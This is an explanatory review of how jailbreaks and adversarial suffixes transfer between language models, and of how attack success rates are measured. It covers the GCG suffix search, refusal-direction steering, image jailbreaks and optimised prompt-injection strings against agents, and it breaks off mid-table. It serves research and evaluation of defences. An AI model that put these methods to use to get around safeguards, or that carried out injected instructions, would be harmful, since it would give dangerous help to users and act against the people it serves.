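# Attackers That Adapt to New Language Models: Transfer, Learning and the Lifespan of Defence Evaluations

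## What can an attacker carry from one model to another, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Some of what it learns could help a person do harm, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack, so the companies that release these models add safeguards, meaning any measures for stopping harmful output. Researchers attack these safeguards to test them, and other people attack them to get the harmful help. Developers replace their models often, so an attack that worked in spring may face a different model by autumn, and a test result from spring may describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. Researchers can measure how much of an old attack still works on a new model and how quickly an attacker can fix the parts that fail, but the usual measure is easy to misread.

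### Safeguards and the attackers who face them

In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests and reinforce the replies that decline, until the model is likely to decline such requests. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads the request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers increasingly combine the two, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The target model is the model under attack, together with its filters when a test includes them.

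A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Many jailbreaks produce only one bad answer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks, which a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate help with a harmful project that takes many exchanges. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, though studies differ on what share counts as "most". Davies works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested.

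Attackers also differ in what they can see. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them by goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the chance of a particular reply. With gradients, a program can search for an adversarial suffix, a short string that makes the model comply with a request when added to the end of it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read replies.

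When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can be a white-box attacker. AISI notes that users can cheaply strip out such a model's refusal training and switch off its filters, so they hardly need a jailbreak for it. But attackers can still use the open model to practise, with full white-box access, before attacking a closed model whose replies are all they can see.

### A text, an attacker or an algorithm

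An attacker develops an attack on a source model, and success on a different model, the target, is called transfer. The term covers several different events, because an attacker can carry more than one thing from one model to another.

The simplest thing an attacker can carry to a new model is a fixed attack text, such as a suffix or a template into which each new request is inserted. The attacker reuses this text unchanged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this an attack instance and define it as a transformation that turns a harmful request into a new prompt. They distinguish it from a jailbreaking method, a process that takes a source model, some practice requests and a way of scoring replies, and produces a set of such transformations.

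An attacker policy lies between the two. It is a model or procedure that generates attempts and can write a different one for every request. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) represent it as a probability distribution over the prompts an attacker might write for a given harmful request. Two of the three attackers they study are language models trained to write such prompts. A trained policy keeps what it learned about the models it was trained against, and some of that may be wrong for a new model. A developer who blocks one text the policy wrote must still deal with the others it could write.

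An attacker can carry over just the algorithm that produces attacks, without any attack text or learned behaviour. The attacker then has to run it afresh on the new model, which takes computing time and access to that model, often white-box access. An algorithm can work on some models and fail on others, so whether it transfers has to be tested. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attack algorithms on three small open models, and the algorithms also worked against an unrelated, much larger one.

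In an invented example, Alder is an open model used as the source, and Birch is a closed model used as the target. An attacker finds a text that works for 40 of 50 harmful requests on Alder. Sent unchanged to Birch, the same text works for 6 of the 50. This 12% success rate measures zero-shot transfer, because the attack was developed without any information from Birch. A policy trained on Alder can also be tested zero-shot. If it writes one prompt for each request and succeeds with 10 of the 50 on Birch, its zero-shot success rate is 20%.

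A copy of the policy now gets 20 practice attempts on Birch, using requests that are not in the test, and adjusts to the replies. It then tries each of the 50 test requests once, as before, and succeeds with 22. The 12 extra successes are the gain from few-shot adaptation, meaning improvement from a small number of interactions with the new target. If the policy had practised on the test requests themselves, the gain would be hard to interpret, because an attacker that tries the same request 20 times will sometimes succeed without having learned anything. The proper comparison would then be a policy that has the same number of attempts but does not learn.

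People who test defences face a similar choice. They can run a fixed test, using attacks chosen in advance and not tuned to the defence, or an adaptive attack, designed or adjusted against that defence. Passing a fixed test is evidence about zero-shot transfer, but not about adaptation.

### One attempt and the best of many

Nearly all of this work reports an attack success rate (ASR), which is usually the share of harmful requests that succeed, not the share of attacks. For the one-attempt ASR, the attacker tries each request once, and a judge (a person, a program or another language model) decides whether the reply counts as a success. For the best-of-N ASR, the attacker has a query budget of N attempts at each request, and the request counts as a success if any attempt succeeds.

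If every attempt on a request succeeds with the same chance *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If *p* is 2% for every request, the chance that 120 attempts all fail is 0.98¹²⁰, or about 9%, so the attacker succeeds on about 91% of requests.

Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 20% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. The ASR after one attempt is again 2%, a tenth of 20%. With more attempts it soon levels off near 10%, because the other nine requests never succeed.

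| Attempts per request | ASR if every request has a 2% chance | ASR if a tenth of requests have a 20% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 120 | 91% | 10% |

These two models score the same on a test that allows one attempt per request. If the attacker keeps trying, one model eventually gives in on almost every request, while the other still resists on nine in ten, however many attempts the attacker makes.

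Real models fall between the columns. The security company Gray Swan ran adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with one hundred. The comparison is rough because an adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns should succeed more often than this calculation predicts. The shortfall suggests that some tasks were much harder to break than others.

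Feng and colleagues used this unevenness to predict the ASR after more attempts. They assume that the requests' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from a modest number of attempts. The share of requests still unbroken then falls as a power of N, and falls more slowly the more requests have chances close to zero. From 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because this treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to break.

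Simply repeating a harmful request can succeed without any attack technique. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. When they sent each request 100 times, with an ordinary randomness setting, the strictest judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers, reading the replies informally, found at least one for about 42%. Llama 2 is small and old by now, but the result shows why a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

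A best-of-N figure also requires N attempts that differ from one another. In one arm of its experiment, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) sent the same text a hundred times to a model whose settings removed nearly all the randomness from its replies, so the hundred attempts amounted to little more than one. A simple check for this problem is to count the distinct replies to each request.

### Why success rates from different papers seldom compare

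Suppose one paper reports an ASR of 60% on Alder and another reports 30% on Birch. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that figures like these often don't show either that one model is safer or that the attack transferred badly. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, so a comparison is meaningful only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR validly measures its own probability. They liken the usual practice to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

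Their main example compares attacks that were allowed different numbers of attempts. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for a suffix search known as GCG. The new method drew 392 replies to each request under varied settings and kept the most promising, while GCG drew only one. With 392 attempts, a request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, and most of the apparent gain came from counting the best of many attempts. They also gave one of these models 160 unaltered requests from another benchmark, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original benchmark had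 scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

Which attack is stronger can also depend on the size of the budget, even when every attack gets the same one. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven black-box attacks the same number of calls to the target model. On a small Llama model, an attack in which a second language model refines its prompts led simple random variation by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After one hundred calls, random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%. They propose publishing the whole curve of success against calls. That curve still describes only one configuration of an attack, which can understate what the attack can do. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested three sets of instructions for one attack on a small open model. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least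 one of the three succeeded on 88%. Calls and settings also leave out the labour of devising an attack, which is why AISI counts expert hours.

ASR also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in a well-known benchmark. They judged that answering would clearly break the company's policy for one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such requests raises its ASR without doing anything wrong. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly found that some requests in another standard set succeed with no attack even on newer models, possibly because company policies have since changed.

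The choice of judge may cause the most measurement problems. Nguyen and colleagues measured a translation-based attack's success rate at 96.0% with a judge that only looks for common refusal phrases, and at 2.7% with a language model that checks whether the reply is specific and convincing. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor help. More careful automated judges also disagree with each other. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four of them on 596 replies with human labels. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies and one small general-purpose model caught 6%, though Gao had not tuned the instructions to the general-purpose models, and better wording might have helped.

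Large budgets make these errors worse, because each further attempt is another chance for the judge to label a harmless reply harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges were on average only slightly better than chance. The judges would do better in ordinary use, since people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate (ASR). In one of their comparisons, the attack that used the most samples had the highest ASR before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

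Some comparisons between models hold even when the judge changes. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a phrase-matching judge and a language-model judge gave different ASRs for 79 models but ranked them in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.87). A study that uses the same judge, budget and requests for many models can therefore help show which are weaker, even if its percentages are inaccurate.

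Transfer experiments measure how far an attack's success rate falls between two particular models, so a ranking is not enough. A judge can distort this measurement by erring differently on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true success rate is 50% on both models and the judge classifies 80% of replies correctly on each. On one model, it recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, giving a measured ASR of 46%. On the other, those figures are 90% and 30%, giving a measured ASR of 60%. An experimenter would therefore report a 14-point difference between two equally vulnerable models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge against human labels separately for each target model and each attack, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

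## Do universal suffixes found on one model work on others?

A universal suffix is a single string that an attacker can add to many different harmful requests. Researchers have also used "universal" to describe a string that works on many different models, which is a separate property. In the earlier invented example, the text that worked for most requests on Alder but few on Birch was nearly universal over requests but not over models. Conversely, a text might get every model to answer one request but no others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) avoids the confusion by using "universality" only for requests and "transferability" for models.

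A suffix found using one request sometimes turns out to be universal over requests. *AnchorRep* (2026) searched for suffixes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using one request at a time, and then tested each suffix on other requests. The best suffix, found using a request about attacking databases, worked on 93.1% of the others. These tests used only one model, so they don't show whether the suffixes are universal over models.

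### The 2023 suffixes

The claim that suffixes carry over between models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's search algorithm is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program has to swap whole tokens, because it can't change one slightly as it can the colour of a pixel. GCG uses gradients to shortlist promising swaps, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

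The search favours suffixes that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun that way usually goes on to answer. To find one suffix for many requests and several models, Zou and colleagues added up the scores. In simplified form, the search looks for the suffix *s* that minimises

L(*s*) = − Σₘ Σᵣ log Pₘ(*a*ᵣ | *r*, *s*)

where *r* runs over the practice requests, *m* runs over the source models, and Pₘ is the probability that model *m* gives the agreeable opening *a*ᵣ when it receives request *r* with the suffix. The sum over requests pushes the search towards universality over requests, and the sum over models pushes it towards suffixes that work on all the source models. No other model appears in the formula, so only a test can show whether the suffix works elsewhere.

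When the search used one source model and 25 practice requests, the suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna-7B and 84% on the chat version of Llama 2 with the same number of weights, 7 billion. For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. The best of the three worked nearly 100% of the time on several open models not used in the search. They also tried 388 new requests on five closed models.

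| Closed model | Plain request | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column contains the best-known figures, but a request counts there as a success if any of four suffixes works, either one of the three originals or one made by joining them. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. No single original suffix worked on more than half the requests on any closed model. The joined suffix worked on 79.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, but it did worse than the shorter ones on GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

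These results were still striking because the search never used the closed models, but transfer was already uneven. The suffixes almost never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, but they worked for nearly half the requests on its predecessor. Adding Guanaco to the source models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and lowered it slightly on GPT-4. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, which Zou and colleagues read as a sign that the suffix was fitting its source models too closely.

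### The challenge from thirteen open models

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested the claim on a wider range of models. The researchers ran GCG on the three sets of source models that had worked best in 2023, made three suffixes from each set, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured the gain in ASR, the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, to avoid crediting the suffix when a model would answer harmful requests anyway. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to find them, which should have favoured the attack.

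The suffixes often worked on some models, such as MPT-7B, but on six of the 13 the average gain was close to zero. These six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were the only ones whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety. In this training, people or other models compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. The developers of the other seven had relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. These seven were generally easier targets, though OpenChat-3.5 was also resistant.

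Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But poor transfer is hard to interpret when a suffix barely works on its source model. When Meade and colleagues ran the search on the 13B version, the average gain on that model was only 4 percentage points. When they ran it on both versions together, two of the three suffixes produced no harmful replies from either. So for the preference-optimised models, it was often difficult to find a suffix that worked even on the source model.

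Another experiment showed that a model's refusals of plain harmful requests are a poor guide to its resistance to suffixes. Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, and fine-tuned it to imitate the chat version's replies. Across five benchmarks, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of plain requests, and the chat version gave none. But 100 steps of suffix search raised the fine-tuned model's ASR by at least 40 percentage points, while the same number of steps on the chat version did not raise its ASR at all.

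The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a milder title than the preprint and softens the claim that the suffixes "are not universal" to "not consistently transferable". Meade and colleagues use the new wording to mean that a suffix from one set of source models fails to transfer to a majority of the others, not that no transferable suffix exists.

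In the journal version, two other attack algorithms gave similarly patchy transfer, so the problem wasn't specific to GCG. Meade and colleagues also replicated the 2023 experiment with its original settings and its original judge, which checks replies for set phrases. They got similar results on four of the original models and no transfer to the 7B Llama 2 chat model, for which Zou and colleagues had reported no transfer result. Meade and colleagues conclude that the two papers disagree mainly because theirs includes a wider range of models. If so, a study's average transfer rate depends heavily on which models it tests.

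The new version weakens the case that preference optimisation is what protects a model. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3B model twice on the same data, once with fine-tuning and once with preference optimisation, and GCG broke both resulting models equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for preference optimisation to work well, but this was their only like-for-like comparison. The resistant models also differ from the others in their data and, in several cases, in how much testing by human attackers they went through. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

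### Image jailbreaks and nearly identical models

Attacks are much easier to search for on vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, because an attacker with white-box access can adjust every pixel by tiny amounts until the picture makes the model comply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such pictures transfer between more than 40 open vision-language models. An optimised picture always worked on the model they had optimised it on, and it worked across many requests. But it had almost no effect on any other model, even when the two models shared the same image-processing part or the same language model.

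Using more source models didn't help either. Schaeffer and colleagues extended an approach that Zou and colleagues had used with text, optimising single pictures against eight models at once. This took about as many steps as attacking one model. Each picture broke all eight models but failed on every model outside the group.

The exceptions were nearly identical models. In some pairs, both models started from identical components, and the only difference was the target's extra training data. Another language model scored how harmful and useful the replies were. On these targets, the picture raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. A picture also partly transferred to later stages of the same model's training, but the effect faded as training went on. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, not far above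 the 30% without an attack.

Pictures transferred much better when they were optimised on eight close relatives of the target at once, scoring close to the maximum on the target. The same method failed on one target that had started from the same components but had gone through an extra stage of training. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker could not know in advance which models were similar enough.

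Text suffixes can be just as fragile. *Snare* (2026) added a small set of extra weights to each of several open models and found that almost no suffixes transferred between the original and modified versions, in either direction. However, those weights were trained as a defence against suffixes, so an ordinary update might break fewer suffixes.

The earlier failure of images to transfer may also reflect the search methods of the time. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that transfer to new requests and new models. Its method restricts the patterns the search can use and rewards replies for having the right meaning rather than an exact wording. The paper attributes earlier failures to images that fitted a single source model too closely.

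### A test within model families

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, measured both kinds of universality on newer small models. GCG normally searches for a suffix that makes the model start its reply agreeably. Akar instead searched for a suffix that reproduces the internal activity caused by artificially pushing the model away from refusing.

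Akar optimised one suffix on Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 22 practice requests from different categories of harm. The suffix worked on 45.5% of those requests on Gemma-2-2B, 9.1% on the older Gemma-1.1-2B and none on the larger Gemma-2-9B. On 22 new requests, it worked on 31.8% on Gemma-2-2B, but this rate is not a fair comparison for the other two models, which Akar tested on the practice requests. The table gives the rates on practice requests for all three source models, along with a repeat that used 20 requests from only four categories.

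| Source model | Tested on | 22 requests, 22 categories | 20 requests, 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Itself | 45.5% | 45% |
| | Gemma-1.1-2B | 9.1% | 5% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Itself | 45.5% | 35% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.8% | 40% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 9.1% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Itself | 36.4% | 65% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 4.5% | 10% |

The smallest success rates are weak evidence because the tests used so few requests. The 9.1% is two requests out of 22, and the four main models in the thesis answered between one and three of the 22 with no suffix. The complete failure on Gemma-2-9B also doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a suffix with a true rate of 10% would still fail on all 22 requests about one time in ten. In the repeat, the suffix worked on two of 20 requests on the larger Gemma and on one of 20 on the older one. Akar also used only one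 random starting point for each suffix. The broad pattern is clearer, in that transfer was poor in the Gemma and Llama families and better, though uneven, between the Qwen models.

Akar also used the method to find harmless suffixes that make models answer in German. One of these worked on 95% of practice requests on both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, although the jailbreak suffix had nearly stopped working when transferred between the same two models. Optimised suffixes therefore do not always transfer poorly.

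### Closed models since 2023

Suffixes made on Vicuna still work well on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), an improved search on Vicuna-7B produced a universal suffix that succeeded on 82% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also beat earlier suffix attacks on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini, but its success rates on those models were low. *SALSA* (2026), which trains a model to write suffixes, found that an earlier suffix generator's success on GPT-4o depended strongly on which models had supplied its training suffixes.

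*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports results for two later OpenAI models. On GPT-4.1, transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests, compared with 16.3% for plain requests, so the suffixes added about 15 points. On GPT-5, both rates were zero. The researchers reached the models through a service with its own content filter, so the GPT-5 result doesn't show whether the model would have refused by itself. A different attack, which searches for readable wording on a source model, succeeded on 18.7% of requests against GPT-5 with the same filter.

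The widest recent comparison concerns a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG on the small open model Qwen3-4B to find strings to place around such instructions. They then tried the strings on seven other models, using only tasks where the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the hidden instruction, which avoids the usual problems with using judges to score attacks.

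Strings that Hofer and colleagues optimised for a single task succeeded in 61.3% of attempts on the source model and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. Strings optimised across many tasks succeeded less often on the source model (47.5%) but more often on Qwen3-32B (36.0%). In this experiment, strings that were more universal across tasks also transferred better within the model family. Outside the family, both kinds succeeded in less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the many-task strings reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

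The tests used tasks on which the attack had already worked, so these rates are higher than an attacker should expect on tasks in general. Some of the success within the Qwen family may also not be due to the optimised strings, since the injected instruction alone sometimes worked on the source model. Resisting an injected instruction is different from refusing a harmful request from the user, but the low rates on three of the four closed models fit the jailbreak results. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

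These results depend on the search methods used to find the strings, and a better search could change them. *SlotGCG* (2026) spreads its tokens through the request instead of putting them all at the end. In a test on the 388 requests from 2023, a universal set of tokens spread this way and optimised on Vicuna-7B carried over to new requests better than universal suffixes did.

### What "universal" has been shown to mean

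There is good evidence that a single suffix can work across many requests, on models where the search finds a working suffix at all. Despite the title of their preprint, Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from fine-tuned models worked on new requests from five benchmarks, including requests on topics not used in the search. They caution that the benchmark requests are all similar in length and often in style, so longer or unusual requests might be harder.

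None of these studies has shown one fixed suffix that works on most requests across current models from several companies. The failures don't prove that no such suffix exists, because a search can miss one, as both Meade's and Schaeffer's groups acknowledge. But a suffix taken from an open model will probably fail on most current closed models, and a developer can't infer much about a new model from a suffix's success on an older one.

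A suffix that works on 98% of new requests may still not be a universal jailbreak in AISI's sense, which has to give accurate help throughout a harmful project. The suffix studies mostly score single replies to short requests, and their judges often check only whether the model refused. In Akar's test of a suffix on Gemma-2-2B, the model's replies to 63.6% of new requests contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but a stricter judge counted only half as many replies as harmful.

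## Why do some attacks transfer while others fail?

The 2023 suffixes worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, though the search had used neither model. Researchers have two main explanations for such differences. One is that safety training leaves similar gaps in many models. Developers teach refusal with similar methods and similar harmful requests, so if one model's training didn't cover an input, the others' training probably didn't either. The other is that some models represent text in similar ways. Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, called activations. If two models represent requests similarly, an attack that makes one model represent a harmful request as harmless may do the same to the other.

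These explanations predict different things. If shared gaps cause transfer, then transfer should depend on how developers trained the models to refuse, and covering a gap should stop the attacks that used it. If shared representations cause it, attacks should transfer more between models that represent harmless text in similar ways. Making two models' representations more similar should increase transfer, even if their safety training doesn't change. Both explanations could be partly right, since safety training also changes a model's representations.

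The second explanation builds on work on earlier machine-learning models. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the small changes that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models share a significant part of this space. But it also presented constructed cases in which attacks did not transfer.

### Similarity between models

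Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran the largest test of attack transfer between language models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion weights. Each model can be the source of an attack on any other, which gives 380 source-target pairs. They rewrote 313 harmful requests using 33 jailbreak strategies and collected ten replies to every prompt from every model, about two million in total.

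A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much specific, convincing help it gave. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the mean score of the model's ten replies, and its success as the highest score. If two replies score 1 and the other eight score 0, the strength is 0.2 and the success is 1. Scores for the same prompt varied so much that for nearly one prompt in five, the worst reply scored 0 and the best scored 1.

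To compare two models' representations, the researchers gave both the same harmless prompts and recorded activations from a layer in the middle or later part of each model. They then built a graph for each model by linking each prompt to the prompts with the closest activations. The mutual nearest-neighbour similarity is the number of links the two graphs share, divided by the number of different links in the two graphs together. For example, if each graph has 300 links and they share 150, there are 300 + 300 − 150 = 450 different links, and the similarity is 150/450, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts have similar activations within each model, so it can compare models whose activations are lists of different lengths.

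Transfer increased with the similarity between the two models and with the jailbreak's strength on the source model. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation with similarity loose, though no very similar pair of models had low transfer. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

This correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the most similar models usually come from the same family and often share training data, and probably much of their safety training. A listener at the talk pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that a correlation is more impressive when the similarity is measured on harmless prompts, which have no direct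 connection with jailbreaks. The two Llama 2 models that Meade and colleagues compared also show that models with a common origin don't necessarily share the same weaknesses.

The type of attack mattered too. Persona-style jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character or give a respectable excuse for the request, transferred far more often than ciphers, which scramble the request. Angell and colleagues argue that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on the quirks of one model. Another possible reason, which Angell noted, is that a cipher may fail because the model doesn't understand the scrambled request, not because it refuses. He also suggested that persona attacks work by setting a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Nearly all chat models have both kinds of training, so they would share this gap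 in safety training.

Angell suspects that several mechanisms are involved, and that this is why nobody has found a single cause of jailbreaks. Some evidence does suggest a shared mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) extracted a pattern of activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. It also found that effective jailbreaks make a request appear less harmful in the model's activations.

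### The distillation experiment

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by using distillation to change how similar the source model was to the target. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the student was the source of the attacks and the teacher was the target. They trained the student on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. They also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone tends to destroy a model's safeguards. This training data contained no jailbreaks and none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

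This supports a causal claim because the experiment compares the same student before and after training, with the target unchanged, so differences between model families can't explain the change. The student also imitated harmless answers, which gave it no direct way to learn which harmful requests the teacher would answer. If transfer came only from gaps in refusal training, this imitation should have made little difference.

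Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the two other pairs. The researchers then selected jailbreaks whose strength on the student had reached a set threshold, and measured transfer as their average success on the teacher. With the original 33 strategies, transfer rose in all three pairs. Angell called the gain "a little bit marginal", though bigger for the larger models. The effect was clearer when the researchers optimised new suffixes on the student. The improvement was again marginal for the smallest pair, but for larger pairs it was almost 50% and then higher still. These are relative increases, so a 50% gain would, for example, take a transfer rate from 10% to 15%.

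The gain with the original strategies has another possible explanation. The teacher never changed, so its replies to those prompts didn't systematically change either, but the set of prompts that counted as strong on the student did. If training had simply made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still have reached the threshold, and those would probably do better on any target.

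Something like this happened with one well-known role-play jailbreak. Its strength on Qwen 2.5 7B started at almost 0.9, but Qwen began to refuse after being trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, which resists this jailbreak. Angell presented this as an interesting example and warned against drawing large conclusions from it. When a listener asked whether fine-tuning alone could explain the new refusals, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Training Qwen on a third model's answers would help to show whether it has to imitate Llama or whether imitating another model would have the same effect.

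Fine-tuning can have side effects on safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention* (2025) trained students on a teacher's refusals to make them safer, but jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. A student may also pick up a teacher's bad behaviour from harmless data, which is called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, by König, Kazmi and colleagues, studies this effect by altering a teacher's behaviour and then training students only on its harmless answers. The student in Angell's experiment might therefore have acquired some of the teacher's weaknesses directly, and the rise in similarity might have been a by-product.

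The experiment is still the best evidence that shared representations contribute to transfer, but it covers only three pairs, each trained for one pass through the data. Angell and colleagues first wrote that distillation "causally" increases transfer, but changed the word to "systematically" in the version published at ICLR 2026.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

A similarity score applies to a whole pair of models, so it can't explain why one suffix transfers and another doesn't. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied individual suffixes on four open models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they ran the GCG search 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tested every suffix on the 99 requests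 it had not been optimised for, for a total of 990,000 tests per model.

Their analysis depends on the refusal direction, which other researchers had described in 2024. To find it, one records a model's activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts, at a chosen layer. The refusal direction is the average for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones:

**r** = mean(**a** for harmful prompts) − mean(**a** for harmless prompts)

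Adding **r** to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Ball and colleagues used this direction to define three properties. Refusal connectivity is how far a request's activations point along **r** without a suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces this. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to **r**.

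In a two-dimensional example, let **r** be one unit long and point along the first axis, and suppose a request has activations (5, 1). Its refusal connectivity is 5. If adding a suffix changes the activations to (2, 5), the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that uses all three properties to predict whether a suffix will work on a new request. A positive coefficient in the table means that success is more likely when that property has a higher value.

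| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
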